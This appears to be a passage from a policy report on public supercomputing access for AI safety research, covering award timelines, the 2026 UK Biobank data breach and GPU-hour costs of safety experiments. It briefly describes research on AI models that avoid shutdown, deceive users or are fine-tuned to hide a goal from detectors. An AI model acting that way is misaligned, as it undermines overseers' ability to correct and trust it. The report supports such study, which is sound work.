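An evaluator can't choose when a developer releases a model. If releases are equally likely at any time of year, an evaluator would wait an average of six months for the next INCITE deadline and more than seven months after that for access, or nearly 14 months in total. The average for the largest ACCESS tier, calculated the same way, is about five months. Open Access would have taken five weeks from its deadline, but only for an evaluator who was ready while the call was open.

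Developers often replace a model within months, so an INCITE project to evaluate one new model would usually start too late. By then, open-weight models, which trail the frontier by only a few months, would probably have caught up with that model.

The faster routes suit evaluation much better. A small ACCESS request, a discretionary award or a place on Gateway could plausibly be granted while the model was still in use, if security checks did not add weeks. However, these routes offer the smallest awards, a few thousand GPU hours compared with a few hundred thousand through the slower routes. Few public programmes offer a large award at short notice.

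A team could get round this by applying before the model exists. It would propose to test whatever leading models appear during the year and hold its hours until they do. Reviewers might accept that, since the methods would be clear even if the models were not. But quotas can prevent the team from using its saved hours when it needs them. Suppose a team has 300,000 hours over six months, with a monthly quota of 50,000. If an important model appears in the fourth month and the team needs 150,000 hours to test it straight away, it can use only a third of them in time. On DiRAC, hours saved from an earlier quarter would already have expired.

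Programmes have good reasons for these rules, because GPU hours reserved for a possible model release may go unused. They could reduce the waste by letting other projects run interruptible jobs in the reserved hours. On AIRR, officials could treat the evaluation of a worrying new model as an urgent national need and pause other projects for it, though they would be more likely to do this for the government's own AI Security Institute than for a university group. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend a tiered route for rapid access across British facilities, which would help evaluators without requiring special treatment.

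Delay does less harm to most alignment research. A group studying why models deceive their users can work on an open-weight model and keep its copy after newer models appear. Its findings may become less relevant as the technology changes, but a wait of a few months would rarely make the experiment pointless.

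## Control after approval and the UK Biobank breach of 2026

Every check described so far takes place before a researcher receives a login or a dataset. After that, a programme depends on the researcher's promises unless its systems restrict what people can do or its staff review what they did. UK Biobank relied mainly on promises for more than a decade, and in April 2026 its participants' health data appeared for sale on a Chinese shopping site. The inquiry that followed describes in detail how control can fail after approval, and much of its account also applies to supercomputers.

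### The Five Safes

UK Biobank organises its controls using the Five Safes, a framework that began at Britain's Office for National Statistics, which published a version with four tests in 2003. Under the framework, a data custodian asks one question about each part of an access arrangement. The table gives the questions and the answers UK Biobank had when it opened to researchers in 2012, according to its oversight committee.

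| Test | Question | UK Biobank's answer in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Only approved health research in the public interest |
| Safe people | Will these researchers behave responsibly? | Vetting of every researcher |
| Safe data | How much could the data reveal about a person? | Removal of names and other identifiers |
| Safe settings | Does the place where people work prevent misuse? | A contract with strict security terms |
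| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal anyone? | Staff review of publications |

A custodian can judge projects and people before granting access, but control afterwards depends mainly on settings and outputs, where UK Biobank was weakest. UK Biobank sent researchers copies of the data instead of providing a secure research environment. Their institutions signed a contract, the Material Transfer Agreement, promising to keep the copies secure, not to share them, and to delete them when the project ended, normally after three years. A published paper can reveal that a team strayed from its approved project, but not who else has a copy of the data.

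Participants' privacy therefore depended heavily on how little the data revealed. UK Biobank replaces names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code for each person. It also withholds rare occupations, blurs faces in brain scans and gives home locations only to within a one-kilometre square, or ten kilometres in thinly populated areas. The codes differ from project to project, so staff can often trace a leaked table to the team that received it.

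### From downloads to a platform

According to the committee, the software behind today's secure research environments was not available in 2012, and downloading was the usual way to share research data. But *Trust without safeguards*, a commentary in the *BMJ*, argues that British data services have separated access from release for more than two decades. Researchers analyse the data in a secure environment, and someone else checks the results before they are released, because researchers are not experts in what might identify a person. Both accounts may be right, since a service for a small group of statisticians is much easier to build than one for thousands of geneticists around the world.

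UK Biobank changed how it shared data mainly because the data became too large to send. Sequencing the whole genomes of all 500,000 participants would produce petabytes of data, so in 2019 Wellcome gave £20 million for a cloud platform where researchers could work on the data. Four companies that had helped pay for the sequencing began using the platform in late 2020, and other researchers followed in September 2021. The whole-genome data never left the platform, but researchers could still download almost everything else.

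In May 2024 UK Biobank decided that new projects would have to use the platform, a policy it called "platform by default". By then it had sent data to more than 4,000 projects. About 3,000 were still running and could keep their copies until their contracts ended. Researchers who worked with medical images objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, so UK Biobank created exemptions.

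The platform blocked fewer downloads than the rules prohibited. UK Biobank and its platform supplier marked all the files that UK Biobank provided as non-downloadable. But researchers needed to take out averages, graphs and other results for publication, so the platform let them download files they had created themselves, and nobody checked what those files contained. Someone could open a table of participants, remove a column, save the rest under a new name and download it as if it were a research result. The rules forbade this, and compulsory training covered researchers' obligations. The supplier watched for unusual downloads, but it could raise an alert only after the data had left the platform.

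### Why there was no output check

An output check, or airlock, holds each file until a person or a program has examined it for rows that describe single people and counts small enough to identify someone. Researchers can take the file out once it is approved.

UK Biobank estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. At an assumed cost of £50,000 each, that comes to at least £4 million a year, a fifth of what Wellcome gave to set up the platform. UK Biobank decided to develop an automated system instead, which it described as the first of its kind. Consultants began outlining its specification in March 2025, and procurement started in February 2026. UK Biobank expected the airlock to be ready in October or November 2026. The AI software for checking files was expected to follow between April and June 2027, about three years after UK Biobank adopted platform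 by default.

The staffing estimate for checking everything is plausible for a service with more than 28,000 researchers, but UK Biobank could have stopped only unusually large files and had a few people inspect those, along with a random sample of the rest. Such a filter would have caught a less careful person, though someone who broke the data into small pieces might have got past it.

UK Biobank also knew about the gap. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government to keep family doctors' records off the platform until an output check was in place. Coded hospital diagnoses and other health records were already on the platform without one, and there is no obvious reason why family doctors' diagnoses needed the check but hospital diagnoses did not. In its announcement about the new records, UK Biobank told participants that it had passed stringent security checks and audits by NHS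 England. Many readers would have taken this to mean that the existing arrangements were sound.

### Data for sale

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that its data were for sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for private sellers. UK Biobank staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. The great majority offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download for free. Three appeared to offer individual participants' records.

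One of the three listings advertised diagnoses and other records for all 500,000 participants. UK Biobank's staff posed as a buyer and traced the screenshots the seller sent them to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's account to export the data, then offered them for sale. The lead of a project at Tongji Hospital said the seller in another listing was a temporary employee, also unregistered, who had used a registered researcher's account.

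The third listing included a screenshot of participant codes that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The project's lead obtained the dataset from the seller and found that it was not the hospital's own. UK Biobank traced the dataset to another project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. When the committee reported in June, nobody had explained how the Beijing project's codes had got into the listing.

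UK Biobank banned Second Xiangya, Tongji and both hospitals on the Beijing project. Alibaba removed the listings with the support of the British and Chinese governments, and set up automatic searches to catch new ones. Britain's data protection regulator opened an enquiry into whether a third party had committed a crime.

Most of this account comes from the hospitals, and UK Biobank had little opportunity to check it. The committee did not know who the sellers were, why they had acted or who stood to gain. UK Biobank obtained the platform's activity logs back to mid-2024, but these may be incomplete. In its summary, the committee reports that UK Biobank believes people altered the data and exported them from the platform in all three cases. The evidence does not fully support this belief for the Beijing listing. The Second Xiangya project also held copies downloaded in earlier years, so the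 platform was not the only possible source in that case, although the hospital's account suggests the data came from there.

UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. However, its contractor obtained an extract of participants' records connected with the Tongji listing, so the offer was real. It would be difficult to prove that no earlier customer had done the same.

UK Biobank already paid a company to search the internet and the dark web for its data, but its controls had not detected any of the listings. The independent risk expert who advised the committee thought UK Biobank might not have found out about them without the tip-off. On 25 April another anonymous informant reported MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis. UK Biobank traced a screenshot in MUMDATA's training materials to a project at Soochow University, but could not link a dataset the informant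 supplied to any particular project.

### Copies outside the platform

Even a perfect airlock would not protect data that institutions had already downloaded. Before August 2024, UK Biobank allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data. About 700 institutions whose contracts have ended have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. About 200 have exemptions from the download ban, most until the end of 2026. These groups may overlap. The committee thought that some institutions might also have taken data off the platform against the rules.

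UK Biobank had shown signs of not closing projects properly. medConfidential, a British medical privacy campaign group, pointed out that a decade after the first projects began, UK Biobank's website listed around 3,489 projects, only 40 of them as complete (medConfidential's *consolidated biobank questions* (2026)). With three-year contracts, far more than 40 should have ended by then, unless UK Biobank had extended nearly all the early ones.

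Confirmation of deletion is also weak evidence, because an institution may sincerely report that it has deleted its data while a backup or a former student's laptop still holds a copy. The PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, says more generally in *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* that once data leave a controlled environment, people can copy and combine them, and the custodian has little effective oversight.

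Journals commonly require authors to publish their analysis code, and researchers have accidentally uploaded participants' data along with it, most often to the code-sharing site GitHub. UK Biobank pursues these cases, but others may copy the files before it finds them. Researchers who work only on the platform have no local data to upload by accident, which is a good reason to have old copies deleted even where nobody suspects wrongdoing.

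Experts disagree about how much harm the copies could do. In 14 years, UK Biobank has not learned of anyone identifying a participant without that person's cooperation, but someone who did so would have no reason to report it. Rocher and Morley (2026) accused UK Biobank of playing down earlier leaks and argued that individuals are often vulnerable to re-identification. The *BMJ* published their editorial, *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, on 14 April, the day the tip-off arrived. The committee accepted that a motivated person could identify a participant by combining the records with public information, and that hard evidence on the risk was lacking.

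### The nine recommendations

The committee made nine recommendations, and UK Biobank's board accepted them all.

| Subject | What the committee recommended |
|---|---|
| Internal reporting | Tell a standing committee of the board within 24 hours of recognising an incident |
| Participants | Obtain everyone's contact details and be able to write to them all on one day |
| UK Biobank's own systems | Commission an outside security review |
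| Access procedure | Review it from end to end, including monitoring and penalties |
| Detecting misuse | Create a dedicated security team that looks for it |
| Downloaded copies | Have researchers delete them, and audit cases according to risk |
| Platform | Add an airlock, first manual and then automated |
| Re-identification | Commission outside research jointly with other data custodians |
| Appetite for risk | Settle how much risk the board will accept and what controls that requires |

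The recommendations on reporting and participants address mistakes in the response to the breach. The full board first heard about it a week after the tip-off. Many participants learned of it from the news, and the last letters went out on 7 May, two weeks after ministers told Parliament. Few participants withdrew as a result. By 22 May, 158 had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw, about one in 2,700 of those UK Biobank could contact. Earlier press reports about Chinese researchers using the data had led to 166 withdrawals.

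The airlock and the deletion of old copies would do most to prevent another sale. The contract already allowed UK Biobank to audit deletion, so it mainly needed the staff and the will to do so. The committee expected an output check to make a repeat of the incident impossible. The check would probably prevent anyone from exporting a whole table, if the checker recognises disguised files, but the airlock would not stop someone from borrowing a colleague's account and photographing the screen. It would also be difficult to tell whether a trained AI model leaving the platform had memorised any records.

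### Closure and staged reopening

UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April, at the government's request. It stopped running analyses and emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them to expect access again in early May. It later promised not to charge for storage during the closure or for the interrupted analyses. Researchers wrote to say that they had missed, or might miss, thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funding milestones. Most accepted that the closure was necessary but wanted to know when it would end.

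In *UKB-RAP*, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins (2026), then announced a phased reopening from September. At first, researchers could analyse data but not take out results. Later in 2026 staff would check a limited number of files by hand, and by early 2027 an automated check would handle the rest. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, the date depended on outside experts declaring the platform secure and on approval from the government bodies that supply health records. Researchers and their institutions also had to be up to date with training, annual reports and the deletion of data from finished projects.

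The platform was still closed in mid-September, when one user asked on UK Biobank's forum whether researchers could at least continue analysing data if they couldn't download results. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins reported on 22 October that an independent security company had found the platform secure and that UK Biobank was waiting for official approval. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice dated 26 November, described the dataset as reopening in stages, so the platform was at best partly open in early December 2026.

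UK Biobank extended every project by six months to make up for the closure (UK Biobank's *Re-opening the UKB-RAP*). The platform was still waiting for approval on 23 October, six months after the closure, so the extension did not cover all the lost time. UK Biobank also stopped taking applications for new projects and hoped to accept them again in late 2026. The next release of new data will not come until the first half of 2027, according to UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026).

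### The critics and the case for wide access

Some critics had identified the main weakness before the breach. medConfidential's *Annex 4*, from March 2026, noted that UK Biobank seemed to run its platform without output checking. It also complained that no independent body had assessed UK Biobank against the Five Safes and that the list of exempt projects was secret. medConfidential is hostile to UK Biobank, and its paper attacks the organisation's leaders as well as their procedures, but it was right about output checking.

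The June inquiry did not fully meet the demand for independent assessment, because people involved in running the old system were judging it. All five members of the oversight committee already had roles in UK Biobank's governance, and one chaired the committee that approves access. The oversight committee's secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, who had helped to manage the response to the breach. The report does openly describe several failures and include an outside expert's comments, which makes it more credible.

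After the breach, medConfidential questioned whether UK Biobank's penalties were meaningful. In *Biobank's (April) Breach in Context*, it reported that UK Biobank's public list showed no obvious case of a project closed for breaking the rules. UK Biobank may have penalised researchers privately, but private penalties do little to deter others.

Kernohan's *Data security is a question of trust* pointed out that nobody had hacked UK Biobank, and treated the leak as a matter of academic trust and malpractice. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argued that a review before access is not enough. They wanted custodians to keep overseeing the data in proportion to the risk, and institutions to be accountable for what happens to it. A letter in *Nature*, *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science*, went further and called for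 an international agreement on real-time auditing, legal accountability and penalties, but acknowledged that even secure platforms can't fully stop authorised users from misusing data.

UK Biobank defends wide access by arguing that it produced the science. Its staff had already made this case in *The advantages of UK Biobank’s open-access strategy for health research* (Conroy, Sellors and colleagues). When UK Biobank released the whole-genome data in 2023, over 30,000 researchers from more than 90 countries had registered and published over 9,000 papers, according to UKRI's *World’s largest genetic project unveils incredible new data*. By April 2026, the number of papers had passed 18,000, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*.

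These figures are better evidence for wide access than for downloads. The number of papers doubled over a period in which UK Biobank ended downloads for new projects, though many of the later papers must have used data downloaded earlier. Most of the critics' proposals would let just as many people apply. Their main objection was that UK Biobank let researchers take data away without checking what they took. Checking has drawbacks, since it delays results and some tools do not work on the platform, as the imaging researchers found. But nearly all users have since lost far more time to the closure than they would probably have lost waiting for output checks.

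### What public computing programmes can learn

Borrowed accounts are as much a risk for supercomputer centres as they were for UK Biobank. A company ineligible for free computing could persuade an eligible academic to run its jobs, and a foreign researcher who had failed a security check could ask a colleague to do the same.

Misuse of computing usually does less lasting damage than misuse of data, because a computing centre can stop a job and withhold the unused hours. The centre can therefore rely more on detecting misuse quickly and less on preventing every case. Checking every file that leaves a supercomputer would be excessive for most projects, but it would make sense for projects that handle sensitive data or deliberately produce dangerous material, as some evaluations of biological or cyber abilities do.

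Contracts have the same weakness in both settings, because they rely on self-reporting. UK Biobank required institutions to confirm every year that their list of registered users was correct and that they were complying with the agreement. These declarations were neither immediate nor independent, although the committee described them as a "real-time mechanism". An institution that does not know about a borrowed account will report in good faith that nothing is wrong. INCITE's reports are quarterly, but they also come from the people whose work they describe. A programme needs some evidence from a source other than the project's lead.

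Shutting down a whole system could do more harm in computing than it did at UK Biobank. A six-month closure would last longer than a three-month AIRR Gateway award and use up all of a six-month Open Access award. Extending the awards afterwards would not help an evaluator studying a model that its developer had replaced during the closure.

Operators can reduce this harm by preparing smaller responses in advance. If the problem lies in one project, they should be able to freeze that project and its accounts without affecting other users. If users are taking out files they shouldn't, the operator could block all exports while analyses continue. UK Biobank planned to reopen in roughly this way. Had it been able to block all exports in April, it might have kept more researchers working. A flaw that gave intruders control of the whole machine would still justify closing it.

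Penalising a whole institution raises a similar problem. Under UK Biobank's reopening rules, a compliant researcher must wait if another group at the same institution has not confirmed deletion. This gives universities a strong reason to chase missing paperwork, but it punishes researchers who can't supply that paperwork themselves. A computing programme could first suspend the group responsible and restrict the whole institution only if the institution failed to cooperate.

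### How an operator could check that a team uses its award as stated

A safety team might be granted computing time to test models for deception and then use it to train a commercial product. To detect this, the operator needs a description of the planned work that it can compare with what runs on the machine. The proposal could list the models, the kinds of job, the likely number of GPUs and a rough schedule. The team would need to be free to change these, because research rarely goes to plan, but it could record each change and explain it in a sentence.

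The operator's scheduling software already collects some of the evidence by recording who submitted each job, how many GPUs it reserved and how long it ran. Suppose a team has proposed thousands of short tests on an open-weight model, but the records show one job running on 500 GPUs for three weeks. The team has probably started training a large model, and someone should ask why. The records alone can't establish the job's purpose, and there may be a good reason for it, since safety researchers sometimes retrain a model to see how its behaviour changes.

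Account records could help an operator detect borrowed logins, by showing the same account working from two distant places at once or a sudden change in the hours and software someone uses. After alerts about suspicious activity, UK Biobank's supplier added multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). This stops a thief with a stolen password, but it does not stop a user from lending an account to a colleague.

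UK Biobank also compares publications with the approved project and checks whether the authors include the project's registered researchers. A computing programme could do the same with papers, code and models, and ask about any author who had no account or any registered user who isn't credited on the work. Some mismatches will be innocent, because people can contribute to a paper without using the machine. Publications also arrive too late to stop misuse during a short award, and a failed project may never produce one.

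Random inspections would catch some of what these methods miss. An inspector could ask a team to explain a few jobs chosen from the logs and to show the code and results. AIRR had 414 projects in its first phase. Suppose eight of them, about 2%, were misusing their computing time and an inspection always revealed it. Inspecting 20 projects at random would give a 33% chance of finding at least one of the eight, and inspecting 60 would raise that to 72%. Real inspections would miss some cases, so the actual chances would be lower. An operator could improve them by inspecting projects with unusual usage records more often, while keeping some random checks so that no project could be sure of avoiding one.

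Large awards deserve most of the inspectors' attention. At £2 an hour, misusing a 10,000-hour Gateway award wastes about £20,000 of computing, and a thorough inspection could cost a fair part of that. A 1.4 million-hour award is worth £2.8 million at the same price, which easily justifies a few days of an inspector's time.

For independent safety research, it also matters who inspects a team's work. Some of NAIRR's machines belong to companies, and a team might use one company's computers to look for faults in that company's model. If the company could read the team's files to check for misuse, it would see the findings before publication and might learn how to pass the test. The same concern applies, to a lesser degree, to a government that has promoted the company. A programme could let the machine's owner see only the usage records and leave any inspection of code and results to a separate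 auditor bound by confidentiality. The owner would still need to be able to stop a job that threatened the machine, but it could do so without reading the research.

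## How much safety research a public computing award can support

An award gives a team a fixed number of GPU hours, and how much research the team can do with them depends on the kind of experiment. Testing a closed model through its developer's interface uses almost none. Just keeping a very large open-weight model in memory uses thousands a week. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a small amount of new data, can take from one GPU hour to about a thousand. Training a model from scratch can take fewer than a thousand GPU hours or far more than any public programme awards.

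### Tests through a developer's interface

An evaluator who sends questions to a model over an API pays for the text the model processes, and the bill depends mostly on how much text the model generates. The evaluator can't use a grant of GPU hours to pay that bill.

A test in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what it could cost to evaluate a closed model. It has 4,174 questions about situations in which an AI assistant must choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as avoiding a shutdown. Each question is asked in eight formats, which makes 33,392 requests per model. The researchers ran the test on their own models, but an evaluator could put similar questions to a closed one. If each request used 300 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the developer charged $5 per million tokens, the whole test would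 cost about $50. If the model also wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, at $25 per million, the cost would be about $1,700. These prices are assumptions, but a small grant would cover either bill.

Tests of AI agents cost more because the model may work on one task for hours. Epoch AI had GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 per version. An evaluator could run a similar test on public GPUs instead of paying for an API. The cloud company Hyperstack rents H100s at $2 an hour, so $1,000 buys 500 GPU hours. If the $1,000 is mostly the cost of chips, all six attacks would use about 3,000 GPU hours, or 30% of an AIRR Gateway award.

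### Study of an open-weight model's internals

Researchers have to load a model's weights into GPU memory to trace its internal calculations. A model with 8 billion weights fits on one GPU, and keeping that GPU for 90 days uses 2,160 GPU hours. For the largest models, memory determines how many GPUs a team needs, even if the team has only a few questions to study.

Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes (GB). The *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* gives 16 of Nvidia's H200 or H20 chips as the smallest workable group at that precision. Keeping the model loaded for 90 days would take:

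16 GPUs × 24 hours × 90 days = 34,560 GPU hours.

This amount falls between what AIRR's small and large routes offer. Rapid Access offers 20,000 GPU hours, or 30,000 with its one extension, and Open Access started at 50,000. A university group can use only Gateway, whose 10,000 hours would run 16 GPUs for 26 days, or 39 with the extension.

The group could avoid most of this problem by loading the model only when people are working. Running sixteen GPUs for eight hours on each of 64 working days uses 8,192 GPU hours, which is within the Gateway limit. But the group would lose time reloading the model every morning, and on a busy machine the job might not start until the afternoon.

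The best open-weight models have since become larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading one in December 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, is the same size, and Hyperstack measured its compressed weights at 1,561 GB. One user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running K3 on 16 GPUs with 141 GB of memory each. Isambard-AI's GPUs have 96 GB each, so 16 of them hold 1,536 GB, slightly less than the weights alone require.

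Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s. If K3.1 Pro needs as much memory, keeping it running on 32 of Isambard-AI's GPUs for 90 days would take 69,120 GPU hours. Even the working-day schedule would take 16,384, more than an extended Gateway award. *Kimi K3*, a guide from vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, recommends at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, which have much more memory. Using eight of them for 90 days would take 17,280 GPU hours. The same study can therefore take four times as many GPU hours on one machine as on another, but AIRR's fixed award sizes do not reflect this difference.

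All these figures are for running the model. Recording its internal values takes extra memory, so a team would be wise to test its method on a small model before applying for time on a large one.

### Fine-tuning

Safety researchers fine-tune models to make them safer, or to give them a chosen flaw and study what causes or removes it. Fine-tuning takes the least compute of any work that changes a model's weights.

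*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) compares ways of making models resist harmful requests in ten languages. Training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 1 to 2 GPU hours per pass through the data. That time does not include producing the example answers used for training, which researchers have to buy through an API or generate on their own GPUs.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) examines how training a model to reason can make it less safe. Reproducing this effect took about 1 GPU hour for a model with 3 billion parameters and 15 GPU hours for one with 7 billion. Training with a penalty meant to prevent it took about 4 and 20 GPU hours, respectively. The paper's experiments total at least 130 GPU hours.

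Methods with several stages of training need more computing time. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a full cycle of safety training took 232 to 240 GPU hours, or about two and a half days on four A100s, an older chip with about a third of an H100's peak speed. The chips were in a cluster at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, so the work did not require a national supercomputer.

Published results also leave out much of the computing that led to them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested five training methods on three models, repeating each combination three times. Other people had already removed the models' safeguards, so any safe behaviour had to come from the new training. These 45 runs took 450 to 600 GPU hours, but the whole project, including trial runs, took 800 to 1,000. An applicant who budgets only for the final experiments could run out of GPU hours little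 more than halfway through the project.

Fine-tuning takes a lot of computing when the model is very large. A common method of updating every parameter needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold its value and the records that training keeps about it. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need 44,800 GB, the memory of 467 Isambard-AI GPUs, and running that many would use up a Gateway award in 21 hours. Most academic teams would instead add a small set of new parameters and train only those, which needs far less memory but may not change the model as thoroughly.

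### Training from scratch

Some safety questions concern what a model learns at the start of training. Researchers can't answer them by studying a finished model, because its developer has already chosen the data. They have to train at least two models that differ in one respect and compare them.

Tice and colleagues tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes it behave badly. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action in 45% of the main test questions. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the total, cut this to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%, but made no difference on a second set of questions that the documents did not cover.

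Each run took about 20,000 GPU hours, twice what a Gateway award provides. The team avoided most of the computing for one run by starting its ordinary model from an existing version. It also had to generate nearly 15 million documents, partly with commercial models, so it needed money as well as computing time.

The cost of larger runs follows from a standard approximation:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens.

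An operation is one addition or multiplication. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations.

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a single GPU would need 2.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 58,000 hours.

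The assumed speed, about 40% of the chip's theoretical maximum, is realistic for Isambard-AI. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on building alignment into a model from the start of training, reports between 3.8 and 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on the same type of chip. Tice and colleagues' figures imply a slower 3.2 × 10¹⁴ over a whole run. At that speed the model would take 74,000 GPU hours. Trial runs would add to either total, so a careful applicant might ask for 100,000.

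That request is large for a university group but small for AIRR's largest route. An award of 1.4 million GPU hours would cover 24 such models if the team did no trial runs. The team could train versions with and without a suspect kind of data, then repeat the comparison at several model sizes to see whether the effect grows with size.

The table shows how long each kind of work would take on four GPUs, which is what a typical academic had in 2024, and how much of a 10,000-hour Gateway award it would use. The times are approximate because the researchers used different chips.

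| Work | GPU hours | Time on four GPUs | Share of a Gateway award |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle of safety training (*Certifiable Safe RLHF*) | 232–240 | 2.5 days | 2% |
| Fine-tuning project on three models (*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*) | 800–1,000 | 8–10 days | 8–10% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*) | 790 | 8 days | 8% |
| 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*) | 6,300 | 9 weeks | 63% |
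| 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens (Tice and colleagues) | 20,000 | 7 months | 200% |
| Trillion-parameter model held on 16 GPUs for 90 days | 34,560 | Not possible | 346% |
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 58,000 | 20 months | 580% |

A typical academic could already do most fine-tuning without a public award, although more GPUs would let a group try more ideas before a deadline. Public computing helps most with training models from scratch and working on the largest open-weight models. Gateway is too small for much of that work, so the closure of Open Access in July 2026 hurts the researchers who do it more than those who fine-tune small models.

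Tice and colleagues found that the model kept most of the benefit when they added the documents only in the last 10% or so of training. Another team could therefore partly avoid the problem by taking an existing model and redoing only that final stage, which would take roughly 1,800 GPU hours per version. Gateway would cover five versions, with a little time left for testing. This works only if somebody has published a model from partway through training, and it can't be used to study what happens earlier.

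### The largest award and a frontier training run

AIRR's largest award would provide:

1.4 million hours × 3,600 seconds × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

By the same formula, OpenAI needed about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020. The award would therefore be enough to train a model of that size six times.

Developers seldom disclose how much computation they use to train their current models. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of by July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The 10²⁶ figure covers later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.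 One reader replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

| Training run | Operations | Largest AIRR awards needed | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 50 | 17 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 250 | 7 years |

Even the lower figure is about nine times the 8 million GPU hours available in the whole Open Access call.

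The gap already existed in early 2024, when Besiroglu and colleagues reported that the largest language-type model from an academic-led team had used less than 1% of the computing used for industry's largest. The academic model was a model of proteins, trained partly at Oak Ridge. AIRR's biggest award is similarly small, at 2% of the Claude limit and 0.4% of Grok 4's total.

Whether the gap will widen is less clear. Epoch AI found that the computing used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, AIRR's planned twentyfold expansion would cover less than two years of growth. McCandlish, however, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. If he is right, researchers with a fixed award should be able to train a better model each year, provided they learn about the improvements, which companies have commercial reasons to keep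 secret.

Public computing awards are too small for controlled experiments at frontier scale. Tice and colleagues' result suggests that a developer could make a model safer by changing about 1% of its training text, but no outside team could train two frontier models, with and without the change, to check. Outside teams also can't repeat a company's training run to test the company's explanation of how a fault arose.

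Results from smaller models can fill some of this gap, but only where behaviour changes predictably with size. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes one measure that helps with prediction, pretraining loss, which captures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be at that point. But it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. A safety team therefore can't assume that deception or power-seeking will follow the same smooth curve as pretraining loss. It would have to measure the behaviour at several sizes and test its prediction on a much larger model that someone else had trained.

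### What open-weight models make possible

Open-weight models give outsiders the product of a training run they could never afford. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 the best of them was about three months behind the best public closed models. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and counted the days since a public closed model had first reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

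The lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. It was 64 days when Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. It was longer for a team that can't use Chinese models, because the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Major releases since 2024 have mostly arrived two to six months behind, so the current gap is not unusual.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, using its own index of general ability, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. In October it put the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the answers. For an evaluator estimating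 how soon a dangerous ability will be freely available, the private and cyber results are therefore a better guide than Raschka's three months. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

For research on how advanced models work, a lag of a few months is tolerable. For example, a team can fine-tune K3.1 Pro to hide a goal and see whether a detector finds it. K3.1 Pro is close to the frontier in ability, and a large AIRR award would cover many such experiments. But a team that started with K3.1 Pro in December 2026 and worked on it for six months would finish with results for a level of ability that closed models had reached nine months earlier. The team could reduce this lag by automating its tests, so that repeating them on a newer model would mainly take GPU hours.

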